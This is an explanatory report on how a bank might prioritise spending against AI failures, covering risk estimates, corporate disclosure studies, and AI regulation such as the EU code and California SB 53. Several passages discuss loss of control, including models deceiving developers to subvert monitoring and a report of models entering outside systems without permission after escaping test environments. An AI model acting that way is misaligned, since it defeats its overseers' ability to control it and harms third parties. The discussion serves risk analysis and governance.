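Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real organizations. A company could have two groups assess the same systems, one with the list and one without, and check which group finds more of the faults that outside testers later uncover. Until then, the bank can use the factors to gather evidence for its estimates and leave out the scores.

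### The bank's estimates

After estimating each failure separately, the bank arrives at these invented figures for one year:

| Failure mode | Estimate | Expected harm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 40 events at $5,000 each | $200,000 | 4% |
| Discriminatory decisions | 10% chance of $7 million | $700,000 | 14% |
| Leaks of private data | 5% chance of $18 million | $900,000 | 18% |
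| Wrong answers | 2,000 events at $300 each | $600,000 | 12% |
| Goal drift | 4% chance of $35 million | $1,400,000 | 28% |
| Fault in a shared model | 0.5% chance of $240 million | $1,200,000 | 24% |
| **Total** | | **$5,000,000** | **100%** |

The figures include harm to customers as well as to the bank. The estimate for the shared fault leaves out damage at other firms because they would suffer it whether or not this bank used the model.

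More than half of the total comes from two failures the bank has never experienced, so the ranges of their estimates matter. If goal drift has a 1 percent chance of causing this harm, its expected harm is 350,000 dollars, or 9 percent of the total. If the chance is 9 percent, its expected harm is 3.15 million dollars, or 47 percent of the total. The shared fault is even harder to estimate, so the bank shouldn't conclude much from goal drift ranking slightly above it.

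The comparison with toxic output is more reliable. Toxic output would match goal drift only if each event did 35,000 dollars of harm instead of 5,000, or if the chance of the 35-million-dollar loss were below 0.6 percent. The ranking could be wrong if the bank had overestimated both the probability of drift and its damage. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing 15 million dollars is an expected harm of only 150,000 dollars.

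These estimates cover the harm that remains with the bank's current safeguards in place. Toxic output accounts for 4 percent of that harm and receives 35 percent of the budget, but this alone doesn't show that the bank spends too much on it. If the safeguards stop nine out of ten abusive replies, they prevent 360 events a year, or 1.8 million dollars of harm, at a cost of 700,000 dollars.

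## Telling bias from incentive

The bank generally spends more on the AI failures it expects to do less harm. Toxic output gets the most money and does the least remaining harm, while goal drift and a fault in a shared model get the least money and have the most expected harm. Before calling this a bias, the bank's managers should check whether the comparison is fair and what else could explain the mismatch.

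### Comparing effort with harm

Spearman's rank correlation, or rho, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − (6 × Σd²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

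| Failure mode | Rank by budget | Rank by expected harm | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Leaks of private data | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Discriminatory decisions | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Goal drift | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Fault in a shared model | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 60, so rho is 1 − 360/210, or −0.71. With only six items, about 7 percent of random pairs of rankings would have a rho this low or lower.

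A more serious problem is that the estimates leave out the harm that the safeguards already prevent. The safeguards against toxic output may prevent $1.8 million in harm a year. Adding that amount alone moves toxic output from last place to first and raises the correlation from −0.71 to 0.14.

The bank therefore needs to estimate what each safeguard prevents before it cuts spending on toxic output. Its concern about goal drift and the shared fault is better supported, because the two rank fifth and sixth by budget but still second and third by harm after this correction.

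### Whether companies acknowledge the most severe risks

Saeri and colleagues made a similar comparison for large companies. For each of 23 types of AI risk, they compared how many companies publicly acknowledged it with how severe the experts in the Delphi study expected its harm to be. Rho was −0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28.

The study found no detectable link between severity and acknowledgement. The correlation was −0.16, but the interval includes zero and extends well into positive values, so the data also fit companies acknowledging severe risks somewhat more often than mild ones. With 23 risks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.41 in either direction to stand out from chance, and a correlation of −0.16 would stand out only with about 150 risks. The result therefore doesn't show that companies avoid mentioning the worst risks, or that severity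 and acknowledgement are unrelated. It was similar when Saeri and colleagues used the experts' ratings for a world with more safeguards (−0.26, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.20).

Experts rated five AI risks as the most severe. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged two of them, the centralization of power and an AI race, and only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. But 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, which are also among the five. A cyberattack can directly hurt the reporting company, whereas most of the harm from an AI race would fall on others. Saeri and colleagues note that companies that choose what to report tend to cover risks to their own finances and leave out those that harm markets, institutions and the public.

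### Three explanations for a gap

Managers may misjudge how much harm a failure does. They may judge it correctly but work for a firm that pays for only part of it. Or they may deliberately give extra weight to harms that are dreaded or unfair.

| Explanation | What the budget should follow | What managers should say about total harm | What should change the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Whatever comes to mind easily | Estimates that are wrong in the same direction as the budget | Better estimates |
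| Private loss | Costs to the firm | Roughly correct estimates | A change in who pays |
| Deliberate extra weight | Dread and unfairness as well as the size of the harm | Roughly correct estimates, with a reason for departing from them | An argument about values |

Good evidence shows that a financial firm's losses can differ greatly from the harm it does. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties against financial firms. On average, the damage to a firm's reputation, measured by its share price, was almost nine times the fine. But firms suffered this damage only when they had harmed people who did business with them, such as customers and investors. When a firm had harmed third parties, the announcement had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on its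 share price.

Suppose a regulator fines the bank 1 million dollars for harming its own customers. At that ratio, the bank's shares would also lose about 9 million dollars in value. If the bank had instead harmed people who don't do business with it, the fine might be its only loss. A manager could therefore understand both risks correctly and still spend more to prevent the first kind of harm.

### When dread and unfairness deserve extra weight

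Slovic's work gives a reason to spend more on preventing some harms than their expected cost would justify. He argues in *Perception of risk* that officials who don't understand how people think about danger may adopt well-intended policies that don't work. He also thinks the public has good reasons to care about whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly distributed. In his view, experts and lay people must each "respect the insights and intelligence of the other", a line that his critic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes. A bank manager could similarly argue that a racist insult is worse than a billing error that costs a customer the same amount, because the insult is degrading.

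In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) thinks that much of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from what he calls probability neglect. When an outcome provokes strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, which leads people to estimate a probability badly rather than barely consider it. Sunstein accepts that people can also reasonably care whether a risk involves special suffering or unfairness.

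His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine a study in which they might lose $20 or receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

| Possible outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
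| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

This suggests a way to tell a value from a mistake. If people give a harm extra weight because of the kind of harm it is, they can multiply its expected harm by a weight w:

weighted harm = w × probability × harm

The weight is the same whether the probability is 1 percent or 99 percent, so it can't explain why people almost ignore the difference between the two probabilities. People paid 18 times as much to avoid a 99 percent chance of the cash loss as to avoid a 1 percent chance. At the same ratio, someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock should pay $126 to avoid a 99 percent chance. The median payment to avoid the 99 percent chance was $10, which suggests that people were paying far too much to avoid the small chance.

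Sunstein's own experiment is less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the average amount rose by 173 percent when the risk was ten times as high. With a gruesome description, it rose by only 81 percent. The difference was in the direction he expected but was not statistically significant. Under both descriptions, the amount rose much less than a tenfold increase in risk would justify, so people may neglect small differences in probability even when nobody tries to frighten them.

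The other studies he reviews suggest that accurate figures help only somewhat. In one, people saw nuclear waste as much more threatening than radon, an indoor gas, even when the risk was the same. The outrage about nuclear waste had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparing the risk with normal levels reduced the effect to that of about a 2,000-fold difference. Another study found that people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for probabilities.

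Slovic and his colleagues don't accept that errors explain most public fears. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), part of an exchange with Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic argue that cultural worldviews shape experts' judgments as well as the public's, and that a democracy can't simply dismiss popular perceptions as mistakes. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues add that expert cost-benefit analysis hides how regulation endorses one contested vision of society over another. Sunstein replies in *Misfearing* (2006) that culture influences fear because people have a limited ability to reason about risk.

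The democratic argument applies better to governments than to a bank, because customers don't elect a bank's managers. If the managers say that customers care more about insults than about losing money, they should ask the customers. They should also give similar harms the same weight. They would have to count each insult as seven times as bad as its estimated cost to raise the remaining harm from toxic output to goal drift's 1.4 million dollars. But a discriminatory refusal is degrading too, and the same weight would raise the figure for discrimination from 700,000 dollars to 4.9 million. The managers' own principle would then favor spending more on preventing discrimination than on preventing toxic output, but the bank does the opposite.

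### What companies told investors before and after 1,901 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold their shares.

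The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the 24 types in the AI Risk Repository. In samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages).

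For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had suitable filings from both before and after. The researchers checked whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk and whether it did so in its next filing. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after.

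Companies never disclosed the type of risk in 950 of the 1,901 incidents. They disclosed it both before and after the incident in 845, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. The table shows, for three broad kinds of harm, the share of incidents whose type of risk companies disclosed.

| Kind of harm | Before 2024 | Since 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures: security flaws, false information and unreliable systems | 54% | 81% | 67% |
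| Representational harms: discrimination or toxic content that affects groups or society | 15% | 97% | 40% |
| Social system harms: disinformation, surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The system failures don't include misalignment, so the 67 percent figure is little evidence about goal drift. The rise for discrimination and toxic content could reflect greater attention to these harms, more lawsuits over them, or both.

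### How well the gap holds up

Companies disclose some types of risk more often than others, so some of these matches could be coincidental. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year 1,000 times. Companies had actually disclosed 62 percent of system failures in advance, compared with 54 percent in the shuffled data. For social system harms, the real figure was 1 percent, compared with 29 percent in the shuffled data.

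Differences between companies also don't fully explain the gap, which was 52 percentage points among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident and 61 overall. The results held whether the researchers dated an incident by when the harm began or by when a database recorded it.

The 2 percent figure depends more on the choice of categories. When the researchers used the repository's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98 to 58 percent, while the share for system failures stayed at 33 percent. The broad domains are a lenient test, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counts as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. Even with the narrower types, almost half of a sample of matches relied on general statements, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed."

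The results fit the private-loss explanation. A system failure can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, while no particular person can sue over a less reliable information ecosystem. Fraud is a useful test because the victims lose money but the platform that carried the scam often doesn't, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies never disclosed the risk in 42 percent of fraud incidents, a larger share than for system failures.

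However, securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so a company that leaves out harm to Turkish news outlets may be following the rules and could still be working on the problem. The researchers had data on disclosures but not on costs, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed incident cost the company nothing or the company failed to report the cost. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

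### Whether companies react to their own incidents

Companies rarely started to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own, as they often would if they simply reacted to vivid events. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and only 99 of these, or 9 percent, were followed by disclosure. For discrimination, the figure was one in 82.

That test may miss some reactions, because the next filing could be a quarterly report only a few weeks later, and many incidents are too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. But a test with a longer window had a similar result. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases of a company disclosing a type of risk for the first time, and only 6 percent came within 12 months of the company's own incident of that type. Many companies had few incidents, which keeps this figure low, but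 the figure still means that something else prompted most of the disclosures.

The timing suggests a shared cause. At the end of 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, 13 percent of the companies disclosed any AI harm. The share rose to 46 percent by the end of 2024 and 57 percent by the third quarter of 2026. More than a quarter of first-time disclosures came in the first three months of 2024, when many companies filed their first annual reports covering a full year after the release. Only one company had disclosed the risk of AI cyberattacks and weapons by the end of 2022, but 45 percent had by the third quarter of 2026.

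Microsoft disclosed five types of AI risk in August 2018, yet more than four years later no more than 5 percent of companies disclosed any one of them. After ChatGPT, companies began to disclose many types at about the same time, which fits a shared shock to attention better than gradual learning from pioneers. The increased attention was not necessarily an error. Many companies were starting to use generative AI themselves, so their actual risk was probably rising, and new rules in Europe and the United States arrived during the same period.

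The shock also didn't affect every type of risk. Even after 2022, at most 2 percent of companies disclosed any of the social system harms. Attention may therefore explain when a company began to write about AI risks, while investors' interests may explain which risks it chose.

### The bank's own losses

The bank can compare the explanations more directly by estimating what each failure costs the bank itself. These invented figures are the bank's own losses for one year.

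| Failure mode | Share of budget | Share of total harm | Private loss | Share of private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 35% | 4% | $800,000 | 26% |
| Leaks of private data | 25% | 18% | $700,000 | 23% |
| Discriminatory decisions | 20% | 14% | $600,000 | 20% |
| Wrong answers | 12% | 12% | $300,000 | 10% |
| Goal drift | 5% | 28% | $500,000 | 16% |
| Fault in a shared model | 3% | 24% | $150,000 | 5% |

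The bank's private loss from toxic output is four times the total harm because some customers see a screenshot and move to another bank. This bank loses their business but a competitor gains it, so most of that loss cancels out when we add up the harm to everyone. For the shared fault, the private loss is much smaller than the total harm because customers bear most of the harm from blocked payments.

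The budget makes much more sense when compared with private loss. The two rankings match, except that goal drift and wrong answers are swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94, compared with −0.71 for total harm.

The ranks hide some of the remaining gap, which the shares can divide into two parts:

budget share − share of total harm = (share of private loss − share of total harm) + (budget share − share of private loss)

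For the shared fault, the budget share is 21 percentage points below the share of total harm, and private loss accounts for 19 of those points. For goal drift, the gap is 23 points, and private loss accounts for only 12. The other 11 need a different explanation, because the bank spends little on goal drift even judged by its own interests. Its managers may underestimate the risk, or they may not know of a safeguard worth buying. The formula identifies gaps that private loss doesn't explain, but the right budget also depends on how much harm each extra dollar would prevent.

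The high correlation depends heavily on one estimate, the private loss from toxic output. If that loss were 200,000 dollars instead of 800,000, rho would fall from 0.94 to 0.37. Managers who overestimate how many customers an insult drives away could sincerely believe they are protecting the bank's profits. The bank should check how many customers closed their accounts after past incidents.

Even an accurate estimate of an organization's own losses can't fully separate incentive from salience. A failure that people can screenshot is easy to remember, and it also does the organization more harm because the screenshot spreads. Both explanations therefore predict heavy spending on preventing toxic output.

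An experiment inside the bank could help distinguish bias from incentive. Managers would first estimate how much total harm each failure does and how much it costs the bank. The organizers would then randomly assign them to three groups and ask them to divide an imaginary $2 million budget among safeguards against the failures. Before dividing it, one group would see no new information, another would see the bank's estimates of total harm, and the third would see the same estimates and be told that the bank must pay for all of the harm. If the second group gave more to goal drift than the first, misperception would be part of the problem. If only the third group gave more than the first, incentives would be the likelier cause.

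### Matching the remedy to the cause

Better estimates can correct a misperception, but they don't change who pays. Suppose a new monitor would cost $300,000 a year and halve the harm from goal drift.

| What the bank believes and pays for | Yearly saving the bank expects | Does it buy the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate, pays only its current private loss | $250,000 | No |
| Correct estimate, pays for all the harm | $700,000 | Yes |
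| Estimates a 1% chance instead of 4%, pays for all the harm | $175,000 | No |

In the first row, the monitor costs 300,000 dollars and would prevent 700,000 dollars of harm, but it would save the bank only 250,000. The bank's managers could understand this and still decline to buy the monitor. Liability for customers' losses or a rule requiring monitoring would change their decision. In the third row, the bank is fully liable but still declines because it underestimates the risk. A better estimate or a rule requiring the monitor would change that decision.

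Regulators can also adjust the size of fines. The researchers who studied British financial penalties argue in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger when a firm harms third parties, because such harm doesn't hurt its reputation. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly suggest that authorities use fines to turn public harm from AI into a financial risk for companies. They note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved its $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. The timing suggests that the cost mattered, but Meta may have had other reasons.

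Disclosure rules can work too. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies that had to report their emissions cut them by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies. Both rules covered things companies could count. Requiring the bank to disclose known cases of goal drift would achieve little while the bank has no test that finds them.

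Insurance can address both problems if the premium depends on the safeguards. If an insurer charges 200,000 dollars less a year for an agent with a good monitor, managers can see a yearly saving from preventing a rare future loss. But a policy with the same premium for every bank could make managers less careful, because the insurer would pay for their mistakes. And if the bank isn't liable for a customer's loss, its liability insurer has no reason to charge for that risk.

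## Deciding how much to spend against catastrophic failures

Even if the bank had to pay for all the harm its AI systems cause, and its managers estimated that harm correctly, they would still have to divide a limited budget. The bank gets the most from its money by spending each additional dollar wherever it averts the most harm. Some failures are much cheaper to reduce than others, so 28 percent of the budget may not be the right amount to spend on goal drift, even though it accounts for 28 percent of the expected harm.

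### The next $100,000

Suppose the bank has another $100,000 a year for safeguards. For each failure, its managers estimate how much of the remaining harm the money would remove:

harm averted = expected harm × share of it that the extra money removes

| Failure mode | Expected harm | Reduction from another $100,000 | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drift | $1,400,000 | 25% | $350,000 |
| Wrong answers | $600,000 | 20% | $120,000 |
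| Leaks of private data | $900,000 | 10% | $90,000 |
| Discriminatory decisions | $700,000 | 10% | $70,000 |
| Fault in a shared model | $1,200,000 | 5% | $60,000 |
| Toxic output | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 |

The reductions, like the harm estimates, are invented. Goal drift ranks first partly because the bank has hardly begun to guard against it. The shared fault has twice the expected harm of wrong answers, but spending the same amount on it averts only half as much harm, because the bank can't inspect or repair a model that another company built. Only the safeguards against goal drift and wrong answers would return more than the $100,000 they cost.

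Toxic output comes last even though the bank's current safeguards against it cost $700,000 and prevent $1.8 million of harm, or about $2.57 for every dollar spent. The next dollar would prevent only 20 cents of harm, which is a reason not to spend more. Before spending less, the bank would have to find out how much harm the last $100,000 of current spending prevents.

Returns usually shrink as spending grows. A $300,000 monitor that halves the harm from goal drift averts $700,000 in total. Suppose the first $100,000 averts $350,000, the second $200,000 and the third $150,000. Each averts more than the $120,000 that the same spending would avert on wrong answers, so a bank with $400,000 to add should put $300,000 into goal drift and the rest into wrong answers. Goal drift would then get $400,000 of a $2.4 million budget, or 17 percent, which is more than three times its current share but well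 below its share of the harm.

This ranking depends on an uncertain probability. Goal drift and wrong answers would be equally good uses of the first $100,000 if:

p × $35,000,000 × 0.25 = $120,000

Goal drift stays first as long as its annual probability is above about 1.4 percent. The bank's best estimate is 4 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 9, so the order would change only at the very bottom of the range. The 25 percent reduction could also be wrong, but the true figure would have to be below 9 percent to change the order. The bank can test the monitor by adding wrongly approved refunds to old case records and counting how many it flags.

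### When nobody can estimate the probability

The calculation is much less useful for the shared fault. The bank put its annual probability at 0.5 percent, but suppose the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Another $100,000 would avert $600,000 in expected losses at 5 percent, making it the best investment in the table, but only $6,000 at 0.05 percent, making it the worst.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best reason to act early against rare catastrophes is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. If the bank underestimates the harm from wrong answers, complaints will lead it to correct the mistake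 within months, but it may not find out that it has underestimated the shared fault until the payments stop.

Even without a reliable probability, the bank can limit in advance how much it could lose. The board might decide that no single model may handle more than half of the bank's payments. If the damage is proportional to the number of blocked payments, this rule cuts the loss from $240 million to $120 million, whatever the probability. Suppose keeping a second model from a different developer ready costs $1 million a year. At the bank's best estimate of the probability, the rule reduces expected losses by only $600,000 a year, which doesn't justify the cost on its own. The board might still pay the extra $400,000 because it doesn't trust the estimate and a $240 million loss could ruin the bank.

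The board can also protect a minimum budget for failures the bank has never experienced. Managers couldn't move this money to another failure before the next review, even after an embarrassing headline. This budget might be worth having because wrongly keeping $100,000 could be a bigger mistake than wrongly spending it. If the bank spends the money on the shared fault and the probability is 0.05 percent, it wastes $94,000. If it keeps the money and the probability is 5 percent, it misses a net saving of $500,000. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst mistake is smaller, favors spending here.

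Anyone who imagines a large enough loss can use this method to justify almost any expense, so the board should cap the protected amount, perhaps at 5 percent of the budget, and ask for the reasons behind the high estimate. It should also favor safeguards with everyday uses. For example, spending $100,000 on practicing how to process payments by hand is justified even at the best estimate if it averts $60,000 of harm from the shared fault and $50,000 from ordinary outages.

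Release conditions work best if managers choose them before anyone has seen the test results. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If a risk isn't acceptable by these criteria, the developer must take measures such as restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model, and must also add safeguards and assess it again.

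In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends similar "if-then" triggers for public bodies. A new capability or a pattern of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, but a bank could adopt the idea. Suppose the bank will accept an agent that wrongly approves up to 5 percent of refunds, and it tests 200 decisions before each update. If 4 percent of them are wrong, the true rate could easily be 6 percent. If the bank releases the update only when at most 2 percent are wrong, sampling error is unlikely to hide a true rate above 5 percent.

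Some harms are too expensive for any one firm to reduce. Suppose 200 banks use the same model, and each faces $1.2 million of expected harm from a fault in it. For $10 million a year, the developer could try every update on a few customers first, which would halve the risk. No bank would pay $10 million to avert $600,000 of expected harm, but if all 200 share the cost, each pays $50,000 for the same benefit. However, a bank that refuses to pay still gets the safer model, so the developer may have to include the cost in its price, or a regulator may have to require the trials.

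### What developers and deployers can each do

Unlike a developer, a deployer can't change the model itself, only how the model is used. Most of the developer's options in this table come from the EU code's examples of safeguards.

| Danger | Developer | Deployer, such as the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Filter training data, train the model to refuse, limit access to vetted users | Protect its account from thieves, fix flaws in its own software quickly |
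| Loss of control | Test for deception and resistance to correction, monitor the model's use inside the company | Limit what agents can reach, keep a reliable way to stop them |
| Fault in a shared model | Release updates gradually, keep the previous version available | Keep a second supplier, practice working without the model |

The bank's spending can do almost nothing to stop someone from building a biological weapon with a model the bank also uses. The bank has more influence over loss of control. The European Commission's code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk, and deployers largely decide both. An agent that can read account records but not change them can do less damage, however badly its developer trained it.

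As a customer, the bank can also ask the developer for notice before each update, the right to delay it, and the results of tests on long tasks. One bank may get none of this from a large developer, but an association of banks has a better chance.

### Which catastrophes the rules cover

Developers often set limits for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Xavier notes that most such commitments are voluntary and that they vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

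Signing the EU code is also voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter is only for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the Act's obligations for such models.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a binding law with civil penalties. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and imposes most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than the million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study of AI experts.

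| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks much easier or more damaging | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such weapons |
| Cyberattack | Making large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
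| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers | Not listed |
| Must the developer hold back a model that is too risky? | Yes, by criteria the developer sets | No, but it must publish how it decides |

The EU code gives loss of control the same status as weapons and cyberattacks, and developers must define measurable levels for all of them. However, its description of loss of control is harder to turn into a test. For weapons and cyberattacks, a tester can compare people who have the model with people who don't to see how much easier or more damaging it makes an attack. For loss of control, the code lists possible causes, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, but doesn't say how much of any of these is too much.

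SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions loss of control only briefly, but other parts of the law add detail. Large developers must describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around their oversight, and they must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, by default every three months. Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

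Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice sets a fixed threshold for acceptable risk. SB 53 requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The EU code goes further by requiring companies to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and stay below that level, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. But a developer that chooses a high limit can still follow its own rules and release a dangerous model, unless regulators object.

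These rules largely don't cover the kind of catastrophe the bank itself faces. A defective update that froze payments at thousands of banks could cost $150 billion without helping anyone build a weapon, attacking a computer system or evading anyone's control. It would not count as a catastrophic risk under the wording of SB 53. The EU code tells developers to consider major accidents and critical infrastructure, but its four specified risks don't include such a fault. The code also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and an ordinary defect may not be one of them. Banks and financial regulators therefore can't assume that rules for AI developers will address this kind of failure.

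### Two developers that acted before a disaster

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

The restriction gave defenders a short head start. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

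The Chinese developer Moonshot couldn't reverse its decision as easily, because it planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Weights are the files that let anyone run and modify a model. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) explains that a developer can't easily restrict access or update safeguards once these files have spread. Moonshot therefore removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. It said it didn't want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

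The model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. But Baptista reports that it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot therefore gave the public a better hacking tool than its last one, even though it made the model less dangerous than it could have been. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

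The two cases are evidence that companies sometimes act before a disaster. One developer gave up immediate sales to the public, and the other gave up some of its model's ability. But cyberattacks are a familiar danger, and tests for them produce a clear score. Neither case shows what a developer would do about loss of control, where the warning signs are harder to measure. The companies may also have had other motives. China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware a week before Moonshot's announcement, and Anthropic could benefit from a reputation for caution.

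### The promise to hire auditors

Six companies have promised the White House broader safeguards. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
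- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The accord may therefore be partly a reaction to these recent incidents. Reacting makes sense here, because the next generation of models could share the weakness that the incidents revealed.

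The accord originally had no dates. In December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

These promises would fill some of the gaps the bank found in its own inventory, since someone would have to check the controls and someone else would have to respond. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies are writing those standards themselves. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company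 must hold back a model.

The accord creates no new legal duties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outsiders can judge the accord better if the companies publish what the auditors tested, what they found and what changed as a result. A statement that an auditor has started work would reveal little about how safe the models are.

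### Neglect or overcorrection

There is serious disagreement about whether organizations need more or less pressure to prepare for catastrophes. Wiener compares rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which each person has a reason to use up a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, but societies can learn from experience to solve the problem together. People misjudge and mismanage an "uncommons" risk because it is so rare that they have no such experience. He expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas vivid dangers that people have experienced tend to alarm the public more than they alarm experts.

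AI doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In the German surveys, the public was more worried than AI researchers about AI destroying humanity or escaping human control. Films and news stories have made such a catastrophe easy to imagine, even though none has happened. Yet only two of the 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledged misalignment as a risk. If companies are neglecting this risk, it may be less because people don't fear it than because companies have little reason to pay for protection against it.

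The opposite worry is that dread leads organizations to spend money on spectacular scenarios instead of on protecting people whom AI is already harming. The experiment with electric shocks suggests that fear can make people almost ignore how unlikely an outcome is. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to reduce people's concern about present harms, but a bank that spends more on preventing catastrophes has less left to address those harms.

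Wiener warns that precaution without careful analysis can lead to misplaced priorities, and that reducing one catastrophic risk can increase another. For example, a developer that withholds a model with strong hacking skills keeps it from attackers, but also from people trying to fix their software. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations secure older systems that otherwise get little attention.

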